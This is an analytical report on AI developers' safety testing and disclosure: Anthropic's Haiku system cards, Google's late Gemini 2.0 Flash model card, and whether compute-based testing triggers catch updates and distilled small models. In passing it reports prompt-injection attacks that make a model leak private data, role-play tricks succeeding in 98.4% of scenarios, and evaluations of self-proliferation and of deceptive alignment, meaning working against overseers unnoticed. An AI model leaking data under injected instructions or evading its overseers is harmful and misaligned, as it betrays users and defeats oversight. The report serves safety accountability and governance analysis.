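Anthropic concluded that the results together ruled out the need for ASL-3, and released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2. That seems reasonable, though the biology results were less uniform than "well below ASL-3 thresholds" suggests. On the first long virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, closer to the 0.85 of Claude Opus 4.1, which had ASL-3 safeguards, than to Sonnet 4's 0.60. Anthropic's public summaries of its models (2026) say that in one evaluation Haiku 4.5 scored "slightly above" Sonnet 4 but "clearly below" its ASL-3 models.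 If this refers to the virology task, as seems likely, it reverses the sizes of the two gaps. In the card, Anthropic made a better argument, which readers can check against the numbers: the high score came mostly from designing genetic sequences, and the model did very poorly at the same kind of work in the second task.

Anthropic had a stronger reason to publish test results for its small model in 2025 than in 2024. Its two most recent larger models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, were under ASL-3, so it had to justify giving Haiku 4.5 weaker safeguards. In October 2024, tests of Claude 3.5 Haiku could have changed its safeguards only by showing that it needed stricter ones.

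The 2025 card also reports refusal results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic used as a baseline. In long simulated conversations about risky subjects, Claude 3.5 Haiku failed up to 25% of the time in some areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed 5% of the time or less in every area. In conversations about biological and other deadly weapons, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more likely than Haiku 4.5 to keep trusting a user who had claimed to be a scientist, even as the questions increasingly stopped fitting that claim. The section on severe risks has no scores for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

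### The newest small model

Anthropic launched its current small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 7 October 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). It was the first Haiku since Haiku 4.5, released almost a year earlier (Willison, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). Haiku 5.5 has its own system card and a public summary of its severe-risk results.

Anthropic again used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, because Haiku 5.5 "is not at the frontier". But Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The 2024 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a similar ability. Anthropic therefore released its smallest model with filters that detect and block requests for such help. On four automated tests, Haiku 5.5 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 or better,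 but not as well as Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic argued that Haiku 5.5 had not crossed its higher thresholds, for autonomous research and for developing new biological weapons, because Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed them and Haiku 5.5 was much less capable. It had left this argument out in 2024. Anthropic also reported an exception to the pattern of larger models being more capable. Haiku 5.5 was better than two larger models, Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

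Anthropic also published hacking scores, which it measured with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of a set of multi-stage hacking challenges, against 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5. This gap helps explain why Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 somewhat looser cybersecurity safeguards than its other recent models. Even so, Haiku 5.5 beat Sonnet 5, an earlier model from the tier above, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym.

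## Gemini 2.0 Flash: a model card four months after the first release

Anthropic published a safety document on the day it announced Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it contained little about Haiku itself. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash seven weeks later and took another 125 days to publish a model card, which has no dangerous-capability results. Flash is Google's line of fast, cheap models, and Pro is its larger line. The last model for which Google had published dangerous-capability tests was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash outscored that model, so the earlier tests could not be assumed to cover it.

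### From the first release to the card

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024. *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (Basu Mallick and Korevec, 2024) announced it to programmers, and anyone using Gemini on the web could select a chat version the same day. Google made the model "generally available", its term for a finished product, on 5 February 2025. *Gemini 2.0* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) announced that release and higher usage limits.

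| Date | Event | Days since first release |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Experimental version opens to developers and Gemini users | 0 |
| 30 January 2025 | Google drops the "experimental" label in the Gemini app | 50 |
| 5 February 2025 | General availability for developers | 56 |
| 15 April 2025 | Model card | 125 |

The January date comes from Android Authority's *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025). OpenAI took 87 days to publish its GPT-4o card. Google took 69 days counting from general availability, so it was slower than OpenAI only if the count starts at the experimental release.

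The February model was also an updated version of the December one. The card reports benchmark scores only for the February version, so it has none for the model people used for the first seven weeks.

### What Google said about safety at launch

In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai presented the new generation as Google's "most capable model yet", built for agents that plan several steps ahead and act for the user. In the post's safety section, Google described its approach as "exploratory and gradual" and said it was performing "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations". (Assurance evaluations are tests that staff outside the development team run to inform the release decision.) An internal review group had helped identify risks, and Google was using Gemini 2.0 to write new red-teaming tests and training data.

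Most of the remaining detail in the post concerned two prototypes. Google discussed privacy for Project Astra, an assistant that uses a phone's camera. For Project Mariner, which operates a web browser, it discussed hostile instructions hidden in websites. Google did not mention its Frontier Safety Framework in the post and reported no tests for weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

Those tests would have been relevant to the capabilities Google was advertising. Basu Mallick and Korevec reported that 2.0 Flash, equipped with tools for running code, had fixed 51.8% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49.0% two months earlier. The comparison overstates Flash's advantage, because Google's system generated hundreds of candidate fixes and chose among them using existing tests and Gemini's own judgement. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both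 used tests of this kind to assess a model's autonomy, while Google published its score only to promote the model.

In the February announcement, Google (2025) added a short passage on safety that described automated red-teaming against hidden instructions and a training method in which Gemini criticises its own answers. The announcement again included no dangerous-capability results.

### What the card contains

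Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is six pages long. It mentions the company's Frontier Safety Framework in only one line, which lists "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among the safety work Google did. The list also includes automated tests during training, red-teaming by people and by software, assurance evaluations, and a review by Google's Responsibility and Safety Council, which made the release decisions. The card gives no score, threshold or verdict for the framework evaluations.

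The line also leaves unclear which Gemini 2.0 models Google tested. Google introduces the list as a description of how it developed "Gemini 2.0 models", so the line would be true even if Google had tested only the larger 2.0 Pro, or had run a few of the tests on Flash and the rest on Pro. Google adds that the evaluations took place "prior to release" but does not specify whether it means the December or February release.

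The link in that line goes to the February 2025 version of the framework, which did not exist when the experimental model was released. Google may have linked to the current text. But a test finished in December would have fallen under the first version, which Google was still implementing, so readers can't tell which version the evaluations followed.

Google did publish some safety results for Flash. They are all changes relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, the September 2024 update of 1.5 Pro:

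- In text conversations, the model broke Google's content rules 1 percentage point less often, both in the main test and in the multilingual one.
- When answering questions about images, it broke them 1.5 points more often.
- The tone of its refusals improved by 1.5 points, and its ability to follow instructions while staying within the rules did not change.

Without the underlying rates, a reader cannot tell whether one point is a large or small share of the violations. Google named excessive refusals as the main safety limitation, such as not answering a user who asks "Do I sound Italian?" None of these results measures a dangerous capability.

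Google promised to publish the missing results elsewhere. It would release a detailed technical report once for each model family, followed by "additional reports focused on dangerous capability evaluations" "at regular cadences". This makes some sense for a company that tests on a schedule, because one round of tests can inform decisions about several models and a single report can describe that round properly. But Google did not say when the first report would appear or which models it would cover. A business choosing 2.0 Flash in April 2025 could not know whether the results would be published before the model became obsolete.

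### What Google had published for earlier models

Google had been more forthcoming about its first two Gemini generations. The technical report on the first, *Gemini* (2023), has a table of dangerous-capability findings for Pro and the largest model, Ultra. Ultra could solve various entry-level hacking challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. Google also ran studies in which the models tried to persuade or deceive human participants, and graded Ultra's answers to more than 360 questions about chemical hazards. It tested whether agents built on the models could acquire resources and improve themselves, and the agents were not close to succeeding on most of those tasks.

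The report on Gemini 1.5 followed a similar plan. According to Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024), Google tested 1.5 Pro for self-proliferation (acquiring resources and spreading on its own), hacking, finding flaws in code, knowledge of CBRN weapons, and persuasion. The model completed 56% of the intermediate steps in the self-proliferation tasks, more than its predecessors, but did not succeed from end to end. The tests of hacking, finding code flaws and weapons knowledge turned up nothing worrying. In several persuasion tests, 1.5 Pro did worse than the older Ultra.

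Outside experts also tested a version of 1.5 Pro for several weeks and could turn off its safety features. They found marginal gains in hacking ability and nothing important on CBRN weapons. Mowshowitz complained that Google described several kinds of testing without giving the results, but he thought the process was robust for a model of that strength.

The report also covered Gemini 1.5 Flash, but its dangerous-capability section named only 1.5 Pro. That was defensible because 1.5 Flash was the weaker model, so if 1.5 Pro was far from dangerous, 1.5 Flash very probably was too. Google had trained 1.5 Flash to imitate the much larger 1.5 Pro, and on the LMSYS leaderboard 1.5 Pro ranked second and 1.5 Flash ninth.

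Google handled later versions of 1.5 Pro less openly. Mowshowitz warned readers that the company improved its models "incrementally and silently", and Google appears to have published no dangerous-capability results with the September 2024 updates of 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash. The most informative evidence of how much 1.5 Pro changed is a footnote in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Under a chart of hacking results, Google notes that 1.5 Pro's performance "has since increased significantly" compared with the results in the 1.5 report. It attributes the increase to better post-training and better agent scaffolding, the supporting software that lets a model use tools, but doesn't separate their effects.

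That footnote is evidence that 1.5 Pro became significantly better at a dangerous skill after an update that left its name unchanged. The public record of its abilities did not change until 2025. The new level may well have been harmless, but anyone who used the published 1.5 Pro tests in late 2024 to judge the updated model or 2.0 Flash was relying on results that were already too low.

### A Flash model ahead of the tested Pro

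The shortcut that worked for 1.5 Flash did not work for 2.0 Flash. The table gives percentages from Google's model card. The 1.5 Pro scores are probably for the September update, because Google used that version for its safety comparison.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 67.3 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Expert-written science questions (GPQA) | 51.0 | 59.1 | 60.1 |
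| Mathematics (MATH) | 77.9 | 86.5 | 90.9 |
| Unpublished competition mathematics (HiddenMath) | 47.2 | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Writing Python code (LiveCodeBench) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| Turning questions into database queries (Bird-SQL) | 45.6 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Recalling facts without a search engine (SimpleQA) | 8.6 | 24.9 | 29.9 |
| Understanding very long inputs (MRCR) | 71.9 | 82.6 | 70.5 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on ten of the card's thirteen benchmarks. It lost clearly on long inputs and narrowly on speech translation and video. Google had told developers in December that Flash was "more powerful than 1.5 Pro", and in the card it recommended the model to 1.5 Pro customers who wanted slightly better quality and faster answers.

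How much this matters depends on the risk. For CBRN weapons, the published tests of 1.5 Pro were still fairly reassuring, because they had found nothing worrying and 2.0 Flash's one-point lead on science questions is too small to suggest that it knows much more about pathogens. Google could have made that argument in a sentence or two.

Hacking and autonomy are harder to dismiss. Google trained the 2.0 models to call tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, whereas it lists tool use as unsupported in both 1.5 models. A model that can run its own code and read the result is a better starting point for an agent, but the benchmarks in the table mostly measure single answers. On SWE-bench Verified, Google announced a score of 51.8% for 2.0 Flash and later gave 34.2% for 1.5 Pro, although the two figures may come from different set-ups. The card for 2.0 Flash does not mention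 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental variant that Google launched in December 2024 and had trained to reason at length before answering.

### Where results for Gemini 2.0 turned up

The best public evidence on 2.0 Flash's dangerous capabilities comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a research paper that Google did not mention in the card. The team, at Google DeepMind, wanted to measure where AI would reduce the resources needed for attacks. It analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified the stages that require the most resources. It then took 50 hacking challenges from an outside supplier, Pattern Labs. The challenges were not public, so their solutions were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

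The experimental version of 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including the two simplest. Google later ran the other 48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model version | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash, experimental | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 7 | 14 | 6 |

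Google puts the easy challenges at a college student's level, the medium ones at a graduate student's and the hard ones at an experienced professional's. The comparison between models is rough because Google gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge in its final tests, more than it gave other models.

The March version of 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical capability level. It had solved 21 of the 48 challenges, while 2.0 Flash had solved 9, so 2.0 Flash seems very unlikely to have been near the critical level. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that current models mostly help attackers work faster and at larger scale, and do not give them breakthrough abilities. They also found that models showed promise in stages of an attack that testers often neglect, such as scouting a target and avoiding detection.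 Google had a reassuring result for 2.0 Flash and a method to explain it, so it is hard to understand why the model card mentions neither.

Other evidence comes from the May 2025 version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, where Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below the critical levels. Google did not name the 2.0 model it had tested, but the sentence makes sense only if it ran those tests before testing 2.5 Pro, which it released in late March. So when Google published the 2.0 Flash card three weeks later, it very probably had framework results for at least one 2.0 model and chose to leave them out.

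Some of what those tests found can be pieced together. On biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google judged that 2.5 Pro gave more accurate and detailed answers than 2.0, but that a user could already have got many of the same ideas from 2.0 with one or a few prompts. Google meant this to play down the newer model, but it is one of the few public statements about the older generation's abilities in this area. Google also tested 2.0 for deceptive alignment, meaning the ability to work against human overseers unnoticed. It gave no scores because, it said, it had since improved the tests so much that the results were no longer comparable.

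Google's full report on the family, *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), came out more than six months after the experimental release of 2.0 Flash. It introduces 2.0 Flash as one of four models in a "Gemini 2.X" family, but its main framework findings concern 2.5 Pro. Google said it ran the full set of tests because 2.5 Pro was so much better than 2.0 Pro. Neither this report nor the 2.5 Pro card gives a separate account of Gemini 2.0's dangerous capabilities, and Google does not appear to have published one.

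According to the report, Google's programme for outside testers covers "the most capable Gemini models, with the largest capability jumps", so they had examined 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro but none of the Flash models. This is a reasonable use of limited expert time. But it meant that 2.0 Flash, which had been free and open to the public since December, had never received the kind of outside testing that 1.5 Pro did, even though it outperformed 1.5 Pro on most benchmarks.

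The detailed safety results Google published for 2.0 Flash concerned attacks on the model. In one set of tests, attackers used prompt injections to try to make the model leak private information. The new model resisted two methods of attack better than 1.5 Flash did. A third method, which builds on natural-language tricks such as role-play, succeeded in 98.4% of scenarios, 16.2 points more than before. Google attributed the increase to the model's greater capabilities, which it said give attackers more to exploit. These figures are useful to anyone building an agent on Flash, and they show that Google was willing to publish an unflattering result for this model.

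### The argument from the experimental label

The case for delaying the model card is that an experimental model is unfinished. Google describes such models in its developer documentation as "not for production use". It releases them to collect feedback and get its latest work to developers quickly, and may replace one with another without notice. A card written in December could have been out of date by February, when Google replaced the model. Usage limits were also lower before general availability, which restricted how much harm a single developer account could do.

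But the same documentation describes experimental models as "available for all users", and Gemini users worldwide could use the chat version of 2.0 Flash from the first day. The experimental label warns customers that the product may change, but it doesn't restrict access for someone who wants help with a cyberattack. Dangerous capabilities matter according to who can use the model, and by that standard the December release was a full public release.

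Google's May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers an experimental version from March and a preview version from May, with a column of framework results for each. Where Google had not repeated a test on the newer version, it said so and explained why it thought the older result still held. Developers can publish a dated card while a model is still experimental and revise it as the model changes.

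The label can explain only the first 56 of the 125 days, because after 5 February 2.0 Flash was a finished product by Google's own definition.

*Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards, states in a footnote that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only", apparently to explain why it has no card. This was the strongest model of its generation and the one that outside experts had tested. If a card is required only at general availability, a developer can offer its best model to the public as an experimental release, replace it with the next one and never publish a card for it.

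### The April 2025 criticism and Google's replies

In April 2025, press criticism of Google's missing model cards centred on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a Fortune article on 9 April, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) argued that Google had apparently broken promises it made to the White House and at the Seoul summit by releasing 2.5 Pro without a report. They did not discuss 2.0 Flash, which had by then been generally available for nine weeks, also without a card.

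On 2 April, a Google spokesperson had told Fortune that 2.5 Pro had gone through development and assurance evaluations before release, and that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". The company did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market first and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison is a little unfair if Google did test the model before release, since the complaint is then about publication, but outsiders had only the company's word that it had.

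Only some of this criticism applies to 2.0 Flash. Google advertised 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks, so Nolan and Kahn had good grounds for thinking that the White House pledge covered it. Google made no such claim for 2.0 Flash, so the pledge would probably cover it only on the broader reading, in which the frontier is fixed at July 2023. The complaint about delay is stronger for 2.0 Flash, because Google took almost 18 weeks to publish its card, compared with about three weeks for 2.5 Pro.

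Both cards appeared within about a week of the Fortune article. The press attention may have sped up their release, although Google had already promised documentation. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in a second article, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that Google called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller report would follow when it made the final version of the 2.5 Pro family available.

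Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card for 2.5 Pro "meager". He suggested that results were missing because Google either had not finished its tests or had adopted a policy of withholding the results until a model was open to all users. Neither explanation fits 2.0 Flash well, because Google had very probably finished testing at least one 2.0 model by then, and Flash had been open to all users for months. A likelier explanation, given in the Flash card itself, is that Google had decided to report dangerous capabilities separately from individual models.

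Google soon moved away from that decision for its flagship, 2.5 Pro. By 9 May, the 2.5 Pro card had grown to 17 pages and included a long section of framework results, which the 2.0 Flash card lacks. Google had also removed the promise of separate dangerous-capability reports from the 2.5 Pro card's introduction.

Bankston also worried that Google's plan to publish a full report "once per model family" might mean no separate results for versions that Google had fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. The plan's coverage also depends on how broadly Google defines a family. By placing 2.0 Flash in the same family as 2.5 Pro, Google could treat one report as covering both, even though the report appeared more than four months after Flash became generally available and focused its dangerous-capability tests on a newer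 and much stronger model.

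## Whether compute and time triggers catch updates and small models

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it stated that none of them had triggered a full round of testing. OpenAI and Google did not make this argument in public for their 2024 variants, though their frameworks allowed it. The argument can show that a developer followed its own rules, but it is evidence of safety only if the developer measured growth against the right baseline model and could measure the kind of improvement that variants usually show.

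### Measuring what post-training adds

A developer knows how much computation it spent on pre-training. Post-training adds little to that total, so to put an update on the same scale the developer has to work backwards from test scores:

1. It tests several models from one family, each trained with a known amount of computation, and fits a curve that links computation to score.
2. It runs the updated model on the same tests.
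3. It reads off the curve how much computation a model without the new post-training would have needed to reach that score.
4. It divides this figure by the computation behind the original model.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called the result the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training computation adds 20 points to a model family's score on a coding test. An update that gains 12 points is then equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10 to the power of 12/20, or about 4x. A gain of 11 points would be equivalent to 3.5x and a gain of 13 points to 4.5x, so one point of noise could determine whether the update reaches a 4x trigger. The same update might gain only 4 points on a biology test, equivalent to 1.6x. The developer then has to choose which figure to use,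 or how to weight them.

Some gains do not fit on the curve because there are no earlier scores to compare. Post-training and supporting software can let a model do a task that earlier models always failed, such as planning a chemical synthesis and running it on laboratory equipment. A technique's value also depends on the model it is used with. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step usually helps large models more than small ones.

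Anthropic's October 2024 policy measured such gains in calendar time, with a limit of six months, because the company had no metric for them. Anthropic called the search for one "an ongoing area of research". *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has since made some progress by varying the compute spent on each stage and fitting a law for how pre-training changes the gains from later reinforcement learning. A developer could perhaps base a metric on such a law, but would need one for hacking or biology as well as for general reasoning.

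Time is easy to measure, but the amount of progress in six months varies. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the group's general index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Anthropic doubled its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, at about the time progress sped up. Models gained about 2 points in three months at the earlier rate and about 7.5 in six months at the later one. These figures overstate what updates alone add, since the index also includes newly pre-trained models. Anthropic also planned to check existing models as needed, which is sensible because users can improve a released model with better prompts and software.

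### Which model the count starts from

A hypothetical developer fully tests a flagship model and then releases three updates, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the previous model. An increase of that size was about two months of progress, based on Anthropic's rough estimate of growth at the frontier.

| Release | Growth since the previous release | Growth since the fully tested flagship | Trigger reached for the first time |
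|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 1.8x | 1.8x | None |
| Second update | 1.8x | 3.24x | 2x |
| Third update | 1.8x | 5.83x | 4x |

If the developer counts from the flagship, a 2x trigger fires at the second update and a 4x trigger at the third. A 6x trigger does not fire in this series, but it would at a fourth update, when the total would be 10.5x.

If the developer instead measures each model against the previous release, every step is 1.8x and no trigger is ever reached. After ten updates, the newest model would be about 357x ahead of the last one tested, and the developer could still truthfully report that no trigger had been reached.

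Of the four framework texts from 2023 and 2024, only Anthropic's second policy specifies the baseline for measuring growth, which is the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's first framework do not specify one, though the word "every" in their triggers suggests that growth is measured from the last round of tests. In June 2024 Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3 Opus, but Opus was both its last fully tested model and its strongest earlier release, so the comparison does not show which of these made it the baseline.

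OpenAI's Beta framework did not name a baseline for its 2x trigger either. Its wording still gave some protection against small steps, because the company had promised to catch any non-trivial change in capability, and a 1.8x gain would arguably count as one.

A stated baseline helps outsiders only if they know which model it refers to, and Anthropic did not identify the baseline model for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

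### How much cheap post-training can add

Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training and estimated the gain from each. They used results from published papers rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a model with the technique matched or beat a larger model without it, then compared the computation used to train the two.

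One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the fine-tuning improved results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation.

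The table gives some of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues. Running cost is the computation needed for each answer, compared with the same model without the technique.

| Technique | Estimated gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | More than 20x on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
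| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13x on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26x on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200x |
| An agent that searches through many attempts (LATS) | More than 10x on one programming test | None | About 80x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5x in science, more than 67x in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
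| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900x at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the post-training techniques it surveyed improved benchmark performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On some tests, a single technique could therefore exceed OpenAI's 2x trigger and Anthropic's 4x trigger while adding little actual compute.

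These figures are rough, and they probably make a typical update look more dramatic than it was. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Most estimates came from the papers that introduced the techniques, and such papers tend to show a technique on tasks where it works well. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning using results from newer models, they found smaller effects. The gains are also often confined to one kind of task, whereas more pre-training tends to help with everything. Finally, a developer benefits from introducing a technique only once. By 2024 every major model already had human-feedback training, so an update could not gain 3,900x from it again.

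In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same approach to reasoning training, the method behind o1, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 9 times as much pre-training to match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Across three science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models was around 10x, while reasoning training had most likely added less than 20% to the computation used.

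They found a similar gain between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, centrally estimated at about 10x, with a range from 1x to 100x. This estimate assumes that Anthropic made the newer model by adding reasoning training to the older one. That is plausible because Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the company has not confirmed it.

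Roughly half of the Claude gain came from training and half from letting the model think longer before it answered. Because these gains multiply, splitting a 10x gain evenly makes each part worth a little over 3x. A developer might therefore find growth below 4x if it tested the new model without extended thinking, but would find growth well above 4x with it. The settings used in the preliminary check can thus determine whether a full assessment is due.

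Reasoning training helped on most of the tests that Epoch AI examined, though about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI raised its biological risk rating but not its hacking rating, although the pattern of gains might suggest that hacking would benefit more. The ratings are coarse, but they are a reason not to infer a change in one risk area from a general estimate of growth.

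Developers have since used post-training to produce new flagships as well as updates. In an analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Yafah Edelman and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A trigger based only on the amount of computation would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Effective compute avoids this mistake only if the developer estimates it from performance after post-training.

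### Distillation

A small model can also become more capable through distillation, in which a developer trains it on a larger model's outputs. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 10x across a range of tests for a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's detailed explanations. The fine-tuning used about 2.5% as much computation as training the small model.

Distillation raises a different problem from an ordinary update. The small model's compute total leaves out all the computation the developer had already used to produce the larger model's skill. An ordinary update also starts from a model that the developer may have tested, while a distilled model starts from a separate, weaker base that was probably never tested.

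Suppose a developer trains a small model with one-twentieth of the computation used for its last fully tested flagship. Distillation is worth 10x, which gives the small model half the flagship's effective compute. Better training methods since the flagship are worth another 3x, which raises that to 1.5x. The small model is now ahead of the flagship but has not reached even a 2x trigger. If distillation worked especially well for programming, the model's lead there could be much larger than 1.5x. Claude 3.5 Haiku had this kind of uneven profile. It solved nearly twice as many coding problems as the fully tested Claude 3 Opus but did worse on science questions, although Anthropic did not say whether it had used distillation.

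In practice, the larger model usually limits what the smaller one learns from it, so distillation is much less worrying if the developer has thoroughly tested the larger model. The difficult case is a small model that learns from a newer, stronger system that the developer has not yet released or fully assessed.

### The case for triggers

Thorough tests are expensive. OpenAI's examples include red-teaming by human experts, biology laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. Anthropic allowed about a month for a comprehensive assessment. At that rate, testing all five of GPT-4o's major updates would have taken about five months of work. The same specialists would have had less time to test new flagship models, where they were more likely to find something dangerous.

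Anthropic defended its policy by arguing that precautions should be proportional to risk, strictest for the most dangerous models and more flexible for the rest. This is a good reason not to repeat a full assessment when an update mostly changes the tone of a chatbot's answers.

A full assessment was also supposed to leave a margin for later improvements. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The margin was meant to cover changes that customers might make through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or that a thief might make in the months after testing. If Anthropic had set the margin correctly, a modest update would fall within it and need no further test. But Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate, and it did not publish the margin for any of its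 2024 variants.

Some research on how post-training works supports the defence. *Select and Improve* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and found that it mostly taught models to choose among and improve reasoning patterns they had picked up in pre-training, with no new patterns emerging. If dangerous skills develop in the same way, testing one model thoroughly reveals a good deal about later versions built on the same base. But a test detects a skill only if the testers can get the model to use it. Reinforcement learning could make a model reliably use a skill it had rarely used before, which would help an attacker even if the underlying pattern was old.

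The cost of testing also doesn't fully justify the developers' practice in 2024, because automated tests cost little. Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers leave a safety buffer by starting protective measures below the capability level known to be dangerous. Running automated tests on each variant would show whether that buffer was still there.

### How the developers rewrote their rules

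All three companies have since replaced these triggers. Their current rules for deciding when a release needs attention do not specify a multiple of effective compute. The table shows the newest version of each framework's rule.

| Framework | What the company compares a release with | Does an update get its own test? | Does a small model get its own test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A dangerous capability level that existing safeguards do not address | Only if it might reach that level, for example after an unexpectedly large gain | On the same terms as an update |
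| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | The last version it fully assessed | A lighter check, then a full assessment if the gain could undermine earlier safety reasoning | A full assessment if it is near or above Google's other models; otherwise at Google's discretion |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | The models whose risks it has publicly analysed | Not guaranteed; the next Risk Report must cover it, possibly in a group | Not guaranteed, on the same terms as an update |

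OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses that threshold's risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how the company has limited a particular risk. Previously, OpenAI looked at how much a model had grown. The company also dropped the old "low" and "medium" ratings, keeping two thresholds, High and Critical.

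The framework lists four examples of deployments it covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, including important ones used only inside the company;
- significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning, if they make an earlier report out of date;
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

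OpenAI requires every covered model to go through "scalable evaluations" before release, which are automated tests with pass marks set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and may order a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. This is a good way to limit the work of testing, because OpenAI can run the automated tests often and save the slow ones for models that need them.

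But OpenAI did not extend the automated tests to every release. According to a footnote, a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. OpenAI does not specify what check would provide that reason. The most direct way to find an unexpected gain in a dangerous skill is to run the tests, but the footnote largely excuses these models from them. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

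OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card one day before the date on the new framework, which treats frontier models differently from other models. The Beta version's broader deployment rule therefore still applied at that launch.

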